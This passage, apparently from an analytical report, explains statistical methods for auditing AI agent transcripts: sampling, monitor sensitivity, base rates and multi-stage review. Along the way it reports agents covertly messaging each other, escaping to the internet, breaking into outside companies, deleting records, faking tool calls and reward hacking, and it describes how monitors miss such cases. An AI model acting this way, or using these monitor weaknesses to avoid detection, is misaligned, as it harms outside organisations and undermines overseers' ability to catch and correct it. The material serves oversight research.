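Someone also has to read these logs. In his September letter to Anthropic, Casar pointed out that, by OpenAI's account, an internal team had observed its models' unauthorised communication as early as late May, but nobody escalated it as significant. OpenAI disclosed the resulting break-in almost two months later. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had seen unexpected outbound traffic before 23 July. When outside evaluators test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, Anthropic now asks them to monitor network activity continuously, along with the model's thinking and actions.

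Billing and computing records can reveal sessions that never touched the outside network. Suppose the travel company's 1,000 transcripts contain 12,000 calls to the model, but its AI provider bills it for 12,600. At an average of 12 calls per run, the transcripts of about 50 runs are missing. The bill does not show what happened in those runs, but it may show whose account they used. Comparing transcripts with computing records might also have exposed the unlogged agents on Anthropic's cluster before they deleted anything, because agents use computing power whether or not they are logged.

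These records are most useful when the agent cannot alter them, because transcripts can contain false entries as well as gaps. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that agents had clearly faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI incident. A network log on a separate machine, or a provider's count of calls, would be harder for an agent to falsify from inside its own session.

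Reports from affected people can reveal harm that the company's own records don't show. According to The Next Web, an outside tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for using its models. They had used models outside their assigned work, including the powerful Claude Mythos Preview. This access had been open for several weeks, but Anthropic closed it within 90 minutes of learning about it.

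Outsiders may also be the only ones who know what an action led to. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records when it attacked a real company during one of the cybersecurity tests. A transcript can show the command and the system's response, but the company would have to say what the records were for and whether it had copies. But outsiders can report only what they notice, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions.

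## When does reading everything beat a random sample?

A company with a complete list of its transcripts can pay people to read a small random sample carefully, or it can run a monitor over all of them, though the monitor will miss some problems. Scanning everything is usually much better for finding a particular bad transcript, but a random sample usually gives a more trustworthy estimate of how common bad transcripts are.

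### What a clean random sample proves

If the travel company draws 300 transcripts at random and people read them without error and find no wrong-card payments, the true rate could still be above zero. But if the rate were 5%, the chance of this result would be about 2 in 10 million. At 1% it would be about 4.9%, and at 0.5% about 22%. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time, so the company can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of its transcripts contain a wrong-card payment.

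The same reasoning works for larger samples. If a share p of the transcripts is bad, the chance that n random picks are all good is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) credits it to papers from 1981 and 1983. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

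Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 100 flawless operations cannot rule out a complication rate of 3%. The approximation is good for samples of more than 30. For ten clean transcripts, it gives an upper bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

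A random sample must be very large to show that bad transcripts are very rare. To show that no more than one transcript in a million is bad, people would have to read 3 million transcripts and find no bad ones. At 15 minutes each, that would take 750,000 hours.

The rule also assumes a properly random sample. Reviewers may find it easier to pick a few tests and read many runs of each, but runs of the same test tend to resemble one another, so the twentieth adds less information than the first. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes a standard correction, the design effect, which equals 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of items examined in each group and ρ measures how alike items in the same group are, from 0 to 1. If reviewers read 20 runs from each of 50 tests and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 4.8. The 1,000 transcripts then give only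 as much information as about 208 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.3% to roughly 1.4%. Bad runs can cluster heavily, as in July, when four of the six that Anthropic found came from a single exercise.

Even careful human reviewers miss some bad transcripts. If they recognise only 80% of the bad ones they read and find none in a sample of 1,000, the upper bound on the rate of bad transcripts rises from 0.3% to about 0.38%. Sampling therefore doesn't remove the risk of reviewer error, but a sample is small enough for a second person to reread.

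Winkler and colleagues object instead that the rule ignores what people knew before collecting the data. In one of their examples, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for medical scans and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. When they started by assuming that the new agent was probably about as risky as the old one, the upper limit fell to 0.11%.

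An AI company with a long history of clean samples could make a similar argument, but a new model may not behave like its predecessors. Outsiders who doubt the company's starting assumption have no reason to accept the lower figure. They can check the rule of three, which is cruder, without sharing that assumption.

### Why samples miss rare runs

In July, Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. Suppose it had instead drawn 1,000 of those runs at random and read them perfectly. Each bad run would have had a 0.7% chance of being in the sample, and the sample would have missed all six about 96% of the time. A clean result would have supported the claim that no more than 0.3% of the runs were bad, which is true but allows for about 420 bad runs.

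To do better, Anthropic would have had to read a large part of the collection:

| Aim | Runs to read, out of 141,006 |
|---|---|
| 95% chance of including at least one of the six | About 55,400 |
| 95% chance of including one particular run | About 134,000 |
| 95% chance of including all six | About 139,800 |

The first figure comes from the chance of missing all six. If Anthropic reads a share f of the runs, that chance is roughly (1 − f)^6, which falls to 5% when f is about 39%. The chance of finding one particular run is f, so a 95% chance of finding it requires reading 95% of the runs.

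Even the sample of 55,400 would probably have missed at least one of the victims. Four of the runs attacked the same company, and the other two each led to a separate incident. The sample would have had only about a 13% chance of including at least one run from each of the three incidents.

These calculations assume there were six bad runs, but that is only the number Anthropic found. If there were more, a sample would be more likely to contain at least one, but any particular run would be just as hard to find.

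When a sample covers much of a collection, the rule of three is slightly too cautious. After 55,400 clean runs, it would allow for between seven and eight bad runs in all 141,006, while a calculation that accounts for the collection's size allows for about six. For animal populations of unknown size, *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross-border pathogens* recommends assuming an infinite population, to be on the safe side. In its example, this raises the required sample from 313 to 332.

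### What a clean scan proves

Now suppose a monitor reads every transcript and people confirm no cases. If there are k bad transcripts and the monitor has the same chance s (its sensitivity) of catching each one, independently of the others, the chance that it catches none is (1 − s)^k. As with the sample, the company can rule out any k that would make a clean result less than 5% likely.

| Sensitivity (s) | Most bad transcripts compatible with a clean scan | Share of the collection people would have to read perfectly for the same result |
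|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 28 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 298 | 1% |

For example, a monitor with a sensitivity of 0.5 would miss all four of four bad transcripts about 6% of the time and all five of five about 3% of the time, so four is the largest number the company cannot rule out.

The last column follows because the same equation applies to both methods. People who read a random half of the transcripts perfectly have a 50% chance of catching each bad one, as does a monitor that reads them all with a sensitivity of 0.5. A full scan is therefore better than a careful sample for finding cases whenever the monitor's sensitivity is higher than the share of transcripts that people could read. In a large collection, even a very poor monitor can meet this condition. If people could read 1,000 of the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's later search, a monitor with a sensitivity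 of 1% would be about 4,800 times as likely to catch any given case.

But while the company knows exactly what share of the transcripts its people read, it has to estimate the monitor's sensitivity, s, from other evidence, such as planted test cases or a careful reading of unflagged transcripts. A clean scan looks the same whether s is 0.9 or 0.01. If the company assumes 0.9 when the true value is 0.01, it will report that there is at most one bad transcript when there could be 298.

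The sensitivity, s, also has to describe the whole process. A case counts as found only if the monitor flags it, later filters keep it, and a person recognises it. If these steps succeed 90%, 80% and 90% of the time, the overall sensitivity is about 65%, and a clean result is compatible with two bad transcripts instead of one.

A single sensitivity figure can hide large differences between kinds of misbehaviour. When Anthropic tested new offline monitors on the incidents it had studied in depth, the monitors caught all but the one involving Mythos 5. A bound based on average sensitivity gives little information about cases that a monitor is especially bad at recognising. The bound is also too low if the monitor tends to miss similar transcripts together.

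Veterinary scientists face a similar problem when a country claims that its cattle are free from an infection. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, explain that certainty would require testing every animal with a perfect test, and that neither part is achievable. An AI company can at least test every stored transcript. Veterinary scientists usually choose a "design prevalence", a low rate that the infection would at least reach if it were present, and calculate the chance that the testing would have detected it. A company could likewise state before a scan how many bad transcripts it wants to rule out, and then check whether its monitor is sensitive enough.

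When a scan of every transcript finds nothing, it puts an upper bound on the number of bad transcripts, and for a given sensitivity that bound is the same for 10,000 transcripts as for 481 million. A random sample that turns up nothing puts an upper bound on the rate, so the number of bad transcripts that could remain grows with the collection. If people read 1,000 of the 481 million transcripts and found nothing, the rule of three would still allow for about 1.4 million bad ones.

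### How a scan can steer a sample

A company can also use the monitor's scores to decide which transcripts people read. In stratified sampling, it groups the transcripts by score and draws a random sample from each group. It can read a larger share of the suspicious groups, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling afterwards.

Suppose the travel company now has 100,000 transcripts and its staff can read 1,000. A monitor has rated each transcript high, medium or low risk.

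| Risk score | Transcripts | Read | Bad transcripts found | Weight | Estimated bad transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Medium | 9,000 | 300 | 6 | 30 | 180 |
| Low | 90,000 | 500 | 1 | 180 | 180 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 67 | | 660 |

Each transcript read is weighted by the number of transcripts it represents. Staff read one in five of the high-risk transcripts, so every bad one they find there counts as five. The estimated rate is 660 in 100,000, or 0.66%. Without the weights, the company would divide 67 by 1,000 and get 6.7%, about ten times too high.

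If the true rate is 0.66%, a simple random sample of 1,000 would contain six or seven bad transcripts, and the company would have to read about 1,700 transcripts to get an equally precise estimate. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-risk group. The estimate would have been 480 if the staff had found no bad transcripts there, and 840 if they had found two.

The estimate does not depend on the monitor being right, because the company knows each transcript's chance of selection and the weights cancel out the differences. If the monitor assigned scores at random, the estimate would still be correct on average, but less precise. However, every transcript must have some chance of selection. If the staff had skipped the low-risk group, they would have had no evidence about 90% of the collection, and weighting could not have made up for it.

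Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested this approach on 1.7 million online comments. They built a simple keyword filter and estimated how common toxic comments were among those it left up. Grouping the comments by a trained classifier's score saved up to half of the human labelling that random sampling would have needed, though the worst designs saved nothing. One good design began with a small pilot sample from each group to find where further reading would reduce the uncertainty most.

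Items can also be grouped by source. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examines security flaws in 31,132 skills, which are add-ons that give AI agents instructions and sometimes scripts. One website supplied 64.4% of the skills but half of the sample, so each sampled skill from that site has a weight of 0.644/0.50, or 1.29, and each one from the other site has a weight of 0.71.

A company can instead give every item its own chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and with a risk score from another model. Every item has a small minimum chance, even if it has no score. Over a year of daily samples, using the risk score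 produced 6 to 11 times as many rule-breaking items as sampling by views alone.

In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the risk score progressively worse. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the range of uncertainty grew by 63% in the worst case. Relying too heavily on the score also widened the range. At the most extreme setting, it was 2.9 times as wide as at the setting Pinterest uses. When low-scoring items have almost no chance of selection, a single bad one that is sampled gets a very large weight and can change the estimate substantially.

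Sampling weights correct for how a company chose its sample, but not for mistakes in reading it. Pinterest uses an AI model to label the sampled items, so it also has people review a random part of the sample.

Steering the sample toward risky runs also helps a company find rare cases. If a rough scan had placed all six of Anthropic's bad runs among the riskiest 5%, a random sample of 1,000 from that group would have missed all six about 40% of the time, compared with 96% for a random sample of 1,000 from all the runs.

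### Decisions that need a rate

To learn which of two models misbehaves less, a company needs to estimate each model's rate of misbehavior. If one model misbehaves in 2% of transcripts and the other in 1%, about 2,300 randomly chosen transcripts from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reading millions more would add precision that the company may not need.

Comparing two models by counting a monitor's flags could give the wrong answer. Suppose both models misbehave in 2% of transcripts, but one explains its actions so persuasively that the monitor catches only 45% of its cases, compared with 90% of the other's. Even with no false alarms, the monitor would flag 0.9% of the persuasive model's transcripts and 1.8% of the other's, so the persuasive model would look twice as safe.

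Upper bounds from clean samples are also a poor basis for comparison, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* discusses. If people read 300 transcripts from one model and 3,000 from another and find nothing in either set, the rule of three gives bounds of 1% and 0.1%, a tenfold difference that comes only from how many transcripts they read.

Tracking a trend requires the same care. Pinterest collects 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, and can typically detect a change of about 5% to 6.5% in the weekly average, relative to its usual level. When it updates the model that supplies the risk scores, it runs the old and new versions side by side to check that the estimates agree. An AI company that replaced its monitor without such a check could mistake better detection for worse behaviour.

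### Decisions that need the single case

After a break-in, a company needs to know which system its model entered and what the model took. Nobody could have worked out which passwords to change from a rate of one in 23,500. Anthropic could notify the affected organisations only because it had found the runs involved, and it then worked with them to repair the damage. It also gave the operators of PyPI, the repository that had hosted Mythos 5's malicious package, technical details they could use to trace the attack. PyPI's security systems had already removed the package after about an hour. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 0.7% chance of including the transcript of that attack.

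Cases like these can justify running a monitor whose sensitivity nobody has measured. Dubois and colleagues point out that people can sometimes act on a flag without formal statistics, whereas general conclusions about a model's behaviour need systematic analysis. Each confirmed break-in gives the company someone to notify and a fault to fix, however many others the monitor missed. But if the scan finds no break-in at an organisation, the company cannot assure that organisation that no model broke into its systems unless it knows how likely the scan was to catch one.

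## If misbehaviour is rare, what does a flag mean?

The travel company's monitor catches 80% of wrong-card payments and wrongly flags 5% of the other transcripts. When one transcript in ten contained such a payment, the monitor's precision was 64%. Suppose the company improves its booking agent and the rate falls to one in 1,000. Of 100,000 transcripts, 100 now contain a wrong-card payment. The monitor flags 80 of them along with 4,995 harmless transcripts, so its precision falls to 1.6%. Its error rates haven't changed, but a flag is now much weaker evidence of misbehaviour.

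### Precision at one in a million

Serious misbehaviour by AI agents may be far rarer than one transcript in 1,000. If ten transcripts in a collection of 10 million contain misbehaviour, a monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% will on average flag nine of them, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. A flagged transcript chosen at random would then have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of containing misbehaviour.

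Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the precision for any combination of prevalence (p), sensitivity (s) and false positive rate (f):

precision = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

The top of the fraction is the share of all transcripts that are both bad and flagged. The bottom is the share that the monitor flags, rightly or wrongly.

The same rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that a transcript is bad are 1 to 999,999 before the monitor reads it. A flag multiplies those odds by s/f, here 900, which raises them to about 1 to 1,111. A factor of 900 is strong evidence by most standards, but the starting odds were so low that the transcript is still almost certainly harmless.

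Lowering the false positive rate improves precision far more than raising sensitivity does. If the monitor caught all ten bad transcripts, it would add only one true flag to the 10,000 false ones. If it raised a tenth as many false alarms, precision would rise almost tenfold, to 0.9%. For half the flags to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless transcript in 1.1 million.

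The classic statement of this problem is Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which is about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. In his example, a system produces a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Axelsson concluded that such a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

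### What a second stage gains and loses

Few monitors can reach a false positive rate of one in a million, so companies usually pass flagged transcripts to a second stage. Suppose the second stage has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and that people then read the transcripts it flags and make errors at the same rates.

| | Bad transcripts | Harmless transcripts | Share that is bad |
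|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the first stage | 9 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| After the second stage | 8.1 | About 100 | About 1 in 13 |
| After people read the rest | 7.3 | About 1 | About 7 in 8 |

The second stage raises precision from 0.09% to 7.5%, because a second flag multiplies the odds that a transcript is bad by another 90. It also lowers the sensitivity of the whole process from 90% to 81%, and human errors lower it to 73%. Later stages cannot recover a bad transcript that an earlier stage discards. Most of the transcripts that human reviewers confirm as bad really are bad, but the process misses nearly three of the ten bad transcripts.

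The table's figures for the second stage are optimistic. The 10,000 harmless transcripts that reach it are the ones the first monitor wrongly flagged, so they tend to look more like misbehaviour than ordinary transcripts do. If a company measured the 1% false positive rate on ordinary transcripts, the rate on these would probably be higher.

A company may overlook this loss of sensitivity if it tests only the first monitor. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial examples of misbehaviour but not how often those examples pass the later filters and reach a person. In the example above, a company reporting this way would give a sensitivity of 90%, although the two automated stages together had a sensitivity of 81%. The difference mattered when Anthropic's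 first stage flagged both of Claude Mythos Preview's mistaken job deletions but neither reached a researcher.

### Choosing a threshold

A company could instead keep a single monitor and raise its threshold, so that it flags only the most suspicious transcripts. The next table gives invented figures for one monitor run on the same 10 million transcripts at three thresholds. It assumes a person needs 15 minutes to read each flagged transcript.

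| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Bad transcripts flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| High | 50% | 0.001% | 5 | 100 | 26 |

If the company's staff have 27 hours, they have time to read the transcripts flagged at the high threshold, which include five bad ones. With the middle threshold and the second stage described above, they would read about 108 transcripts in the same time, and eight of those would be bad. This is the main argument for letting AI do the triage, but it holds only if the second stage can tell apart transcripts that the first could not, perhaps because it uses a stronger model or is given more context.

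Without a second stage, the staff could read a random 108 of the transcripts flagged at the middle threshold. They would have less than a one in ten chance of seeing any of the nine bad transcripts.

The right threshold also depends on whether a flag stops an experiment or only sends a transcript to another model. If a company sets its threshold by the number of flags its staff can read, its staffing will determine how much misbehaviour it misses.

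### From every transcript to 50 a week

Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, at the first stage. The four incidents it found in the scan consisted of seven runs. If each run left one transcript, these cases made up about one in 69 million of all the transcripts and one in 1.3 million of those flagged. The first stage therefore made them 52 times more concentrated, but Claude, the second-stage reviewer, was still looking for something rarer than the target in the worked example.

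Anthropic did not say how many of the 9.2 million transcripts Claude flagged for human review, or how many of those staff read. But if Claude had wrongly flagged even one in 1,000, staff would have had 9,200 to check, which would take about 2,300 hours at 15 minutes each. To keep the number manageable, Claude must have rejected nearly every transcript. Anthropic's finding of no other comparable cases therefore depends heavily on those rejections being correct.

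Most of the 9.2 million flags probably matched what the monitor was looking for. The first stage looked for things like web addresses, which were presumably there. Likewise, many of the flagged contractor conversations came from exercises meant to elicit harmful content. A flag can therefore be correct without identifying misconduct, so a company that reports precision has to say whether it is counting all correct matches or only those that turned out to be misconduct.

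People read a smaller share of transcripts in Anthropic's continuous monitoring. Pistillo and colleagues take their figure of roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week from *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs*, which the Anthropic Institute published in 2026. Those flags come only from Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The same document says that the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Anthropic's August Risk Report says that people read about 50 a week. If the figures describe the same transcripts, a person reads between one in a million and one in two million.

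Suppose ten of a week's 100,000 flagged transcripts contained serious misbehaviour. If Anthropic picked 50 at random, it would have about a 0.5% chance of including at least one of the ten. In practice, software chooses the 50, and Pistillo and colleagues note that the company "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarising and human review steps.

In a 2025 post on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic explained why it had begun to use summaries in monitoring. A model summarises each interaction, then a model summarises those summaries. An ordinary classifier reduces each interaction to a single number, which makes it hard to notice patterns that are harmful only in aggregate, such as a click farm producing fake traffic. A classifier trained on known harms can also miss new ones. Anthropic added that having people read unflagged conversations would be impractical at scale and might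 invade users' privacy.

Summaries can therefore reveal things that a threshold would hide, but each one leaves something out. If the first summary of the Lisbon transcript records only that the agent booked a flight after a payment error, the second summary will lack the missing detail too, and the person who reads it won't be able to recover it.

In March 2026, Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI described a similar system in *How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment*. The monitor could read everything a coding agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought. Over five months, it covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. Among other things, it found agents trying to upload files to the public internet.

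Pistillo and colleagues calculate that OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of sessions for review. Anthropic's monitors raise flags at a rate at least ten times higher, but that rate counts flags before most of the filtering, while OpenAI's counts alerts that had already received a severity rating. The number of transcripts that reach people is a closer comparison. OpenAI's thousand alerts in five months come to about 46 a week, close to Anthropic's 50. The similarity may be a coincidence, or both companies may tune their systems to what a small team can read.

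The monitor issued no alerts at the highest level, but it could have given a very serious case a moderate rating or raised no alert for it. The published counts cannot distinguish these possibilities from a period in which nothing very serious happened.

Human capacity also affects how quickly a company can respond. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic says that its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript. But an incident could easily produce 5,000 flags at once. At 50 a week, people would need nearly two years to read them. A company would presumably assign more staff in an emergency, but the agents might still be running while they read.

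### When people mishandle a correct flag

In the arithmetic so far, we have assumed that a flag is useful once the right person reads it. But people saw several warning signs in the weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and the tests continued.

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, agents in separate training runs began leaving one another messages in May, using an internal store of software packages that was meant only for downloads. The report says that around 26 May an internal team observed an agent taking part in this exchange, as well as cases of forbidden internet access, but it does not say what the team did next. It says that in early July the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders" responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Representative Casar's letter is a little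 more definite, saying that nobody escalated the matter as significant.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep (a search for open network connections) inside the research environment. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation. They also recognised that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later, on 11 July.

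The alert was correct, and the people who received it worked out where the activity came from but misjudged how much it mattered. OpenAI does not explain the advice, but a port sweep is ordinary behaviour for an agent whose task is to attack computers. If most such alerts during cybersecurity tests are harmless, a responder may reasonably expect the next one to be harmless too.

After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the package store offline and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet again the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

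OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In June, the run continued because the responders saw no need to stop it. OpenAI also now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. It is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page, and on rules for which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

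A rule to pause when in doubt is more disruptive when most alerts are false. At the 7.5% precision of the two-stage example, about 12 of every 13 pauses would interrupt harmless work, unless responders could clear the alerts in time. The rule is probably workable for OpenAI because it reserves paging for its most severe alerts, but this means a real case must also be rated severe enough before anyone is paged.

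An agent may keep running for hours even when someone reviews a flag promptly. Pistillo and colleagues cite a later OpenAI incident in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes after that, but the run didn't end for another two and a half hours.

At Anthropic, reviewers made a different mistake when they dismissed some correct flags as false positives. The flags were on training environments, the tasks and scoring rules that a model practises on. An environment is flawed if, for instance, a model can earn a high score by cheating. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to rule on each one that its automated monitors flagged. The mistaken dismissals kept some flawed environments in training longer than they should have been.

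Flawed environments were too common for rarity to justify these dismissals. During a freeze of about a month that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after fixing them. At that rate, even a mediocre monitor's flags would often be right. The pressure of a growing queue seems a likelier reason for the dismissals, although Anthropic does not give one. It says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

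Wrongly dismissed flags can also make a monitor look less precise than it is. In the two-stage example, staff read 108 transcripts, of which about eight are bad. If they dismiss a third of the bad ones, they will record a precision of 5% instead of 7.5%. The company may conclude that its monitor raises too many false alarms and raise the threshold, which would make it miss more misbehaviour. If the company also trains the second-stage filter on the dismissed cases as examples of false alarms, the filter will learn to repeat the reviewers' mistake.

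Outsiders know little about how often this happens. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review flags at AI companies, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. GovAI recommends that companies report what share of artificial attacks reaches human review, what share of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes.

### From a flag rate to a prevalence

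A company that knows its monitor's error rates can in principle estimate the number of bad transcripts from the number of flags, without reading any transcripts. Epidemiologists have long done this with imperfect medical tests. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the usual formula in 1978, in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test*.

The share of transcripts that a monitor flags, q, consists of true flags and false ones:

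q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for the prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

The subtraction in the numerator removes the flags that the monitor would raise even if there were no misbehaviour. The division then allows for the cases it misses. In the travel company's original collection, the monitor flagged 12.5% of transcripts, so the estimate is (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 10%, which is correct. This estimate does not depend much on the exact false positive rate. If the company believed the rate was 4% instead of 5%, it would estimate 11.2%.

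For the collection of 10 million transcripts with ten bad ones, the formula still works if the company knows that the false positive rate is exactly 0.1%. But suppose it uses that figure when the true rate is slightly different.

| True false positive rate | Transcripts flagged | Estimated bad transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 9,009 | −1,102 |
| 0.10% | 10,009 | 10 |
| 0.11% | 11,009 | 1,122 |

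If the estimated rate at which harmless transcripts are flagged is off by one in 10,000, a collection with ten bad transcripts can appear to have more than a thousand, or a negative number. Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero, but that zero isn't evidence that the collection has no bad transcripts.

The problem comes from subtracting f from q. When misbehaviour is rare, the two are almost equal, and their difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either. There is no sharp cut-off, but false flags normally outnumber true ones once the false positive rate exceeds the prevalence, and the problem gets worse as that gap widens. In the example, the false positive rate is 1,000 times the prevalence.

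Measuring the false positive rate more precisely would not make the estimate reliable. To predict the expected number of false flags to within nine, the number of true flags, with 95% confidence, the company would have to test the monitor on about 4.7 billion transcripts known to be harmless, 470 times as many as it wanted to study. The rate would also have to stay the same across different kinds of work, which is unlikely because a monitor will probably raise more false alarms on cybersecurity tests than on travel bookings. Even if the company knew the rate perfectly, the number of false flags would vary by chance from one collection to the next, and the estimate could easily fall anywhere between about −210 and 230.

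For the same reason, outsiders can infer little from Anthropic's published flag rate of one or two transcripts in a thousand. If every flag were correct and the monitors caught 90% of cases, there would be about 111,000 bad transcripts a week on the platform, but if every flag were false, there might be almost none. A change in what employees use the agents for could by itself double the flag rate.

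The company can avoid the subtraction by having people check the flags and remove the false ones. The false positive rate then no longer matters, and the company can divide the number of confirmed cases by the sensitivity of the whole process. In the two-stage example, people would confirm about 7.3 cases on average, and dividing by 0.73 gives ten. Checking the flags takes about 27 hours of reading, whereas the subtraction needs billions of test transcripts. But the company still has to estimate the sensitivity of 0.73 from something other than the flags.

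## How can anyone tell what the monitor missed?

Checking flagged transcripts measures what share of the flags are correct (the monitor's precision), but not what share of the bad transcripts the monitor caught (its sensitivity). If people confirm 90 out of 100 flags, there may have been 90 bad transcripts, all of which the monitor caught, or 9,000, of which it caught 1%. The flagged transcripts could look identical in both cases, so reading them more carefully would not show how many the monitor missed.

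In the log analysis for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an AI-assisted search led Kapoor and colleagues to a data leak in one agent's set-up on TAU-bench, a customer-service test, and they discarded that agent's results. People can confirm such a finding by inspecting the set-up. But even if every finding were confirmed, nobody would know how many similar faults the search had missed.

To estimate the misses, a company needs evidence that does not come from the flags.

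### Planting known cases

To estimate how much the monitor misses, a company can write or generate transcripts that contain a known misbehaviour, mix them with ordinary ones, run the whole process and count how many of the planted transcripts are still flagged at the end. If 285 of 300 are, the estimated sensitivity is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 92% to 97%. This works even for very rare misbehaviour, because the company decides how many cases to plant.

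The interval accounts for chance only among cases like the 300. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives results for several kinds of test case, which show how much the choice of cases matters. These results are for the monitor that read both prompts and output, in the version Anthropic was using in April.

| Test cases | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Artificial transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
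| Runs in which a model completed a hidden side task (Minimal-LinuxBench) | 93% |
| Hard cases from a set called MonitorBench | 87% |
| The same hard cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 63% |
| The same, with another 200,000 harmless tokens afterwards | 32% |
| Real internal transcripts chosen for recklessness or security risk | 5 of 7 |

The first row alone would make the monitor look perfect. The fifth row is probably too pessimistic, since Anthropic runs this monitor many times over a long transcript. Anthropic also used a slightly different monitor for the MonitorBench cases, and there were only 20 of them. Seven real transcripts are too few to show that real misbehaviour is harder to catch than the artificial kind, but they are a reason not to rely on the 100%.

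Anthropic also planted five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic to test the second stage, which filters this monitor's flags. Four came through, or 80%, but with only five cases the 95% interval runs from about 28% to 99%. Anthropic did not similarly test its other monitor's second stage. It regularly changed the filters without measuring the effect on sensitivity, so even a good estimate could soon have been out of date.

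Known incidents can serve the same purpose as planted cases. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts, for example, found the four incidents the company already knew about. But even if those four had been a random sample of all such incidents, finding them would show with 95% confidence only that the scan's sensitivity was above 47%.

### How Anthropic tested its training monitors

Anthropic uses separate monitors during training, partly to catch reward hacks, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. In April, Anthropic reported testing a key component of these monitors on a set of realistic reward hacks. For about 90% of the hacks, the component detected the hack often enough that Anthropic would have rated the problem as severe. The 90% therefore seems to be a share of hacks, not transcripts, and the component could have missed many instances of a hack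 that counted as detected.

The first version of the report, dated 7 April, described this as a test of the whole monitoring system. A correction three days later narrowed the description to one component, so the 90% applies only to that component.

The misses are more informative than the 90% figure. In one, a model tried to use a tool in an unsupported way, and the monitor attributed this to inefficiency. The monitor also did not reliably catch models that completed only the graded part of a task, or one that stated a wrong answer so confidently that an AI grader accepted it. It missed another hack because the prompt described the behaviour as permissible. In each case, the misconduct resembled something more innocent. If these kinds of hacks became more common in training, the monitor's sensitivity would fall without any change to the monitor.

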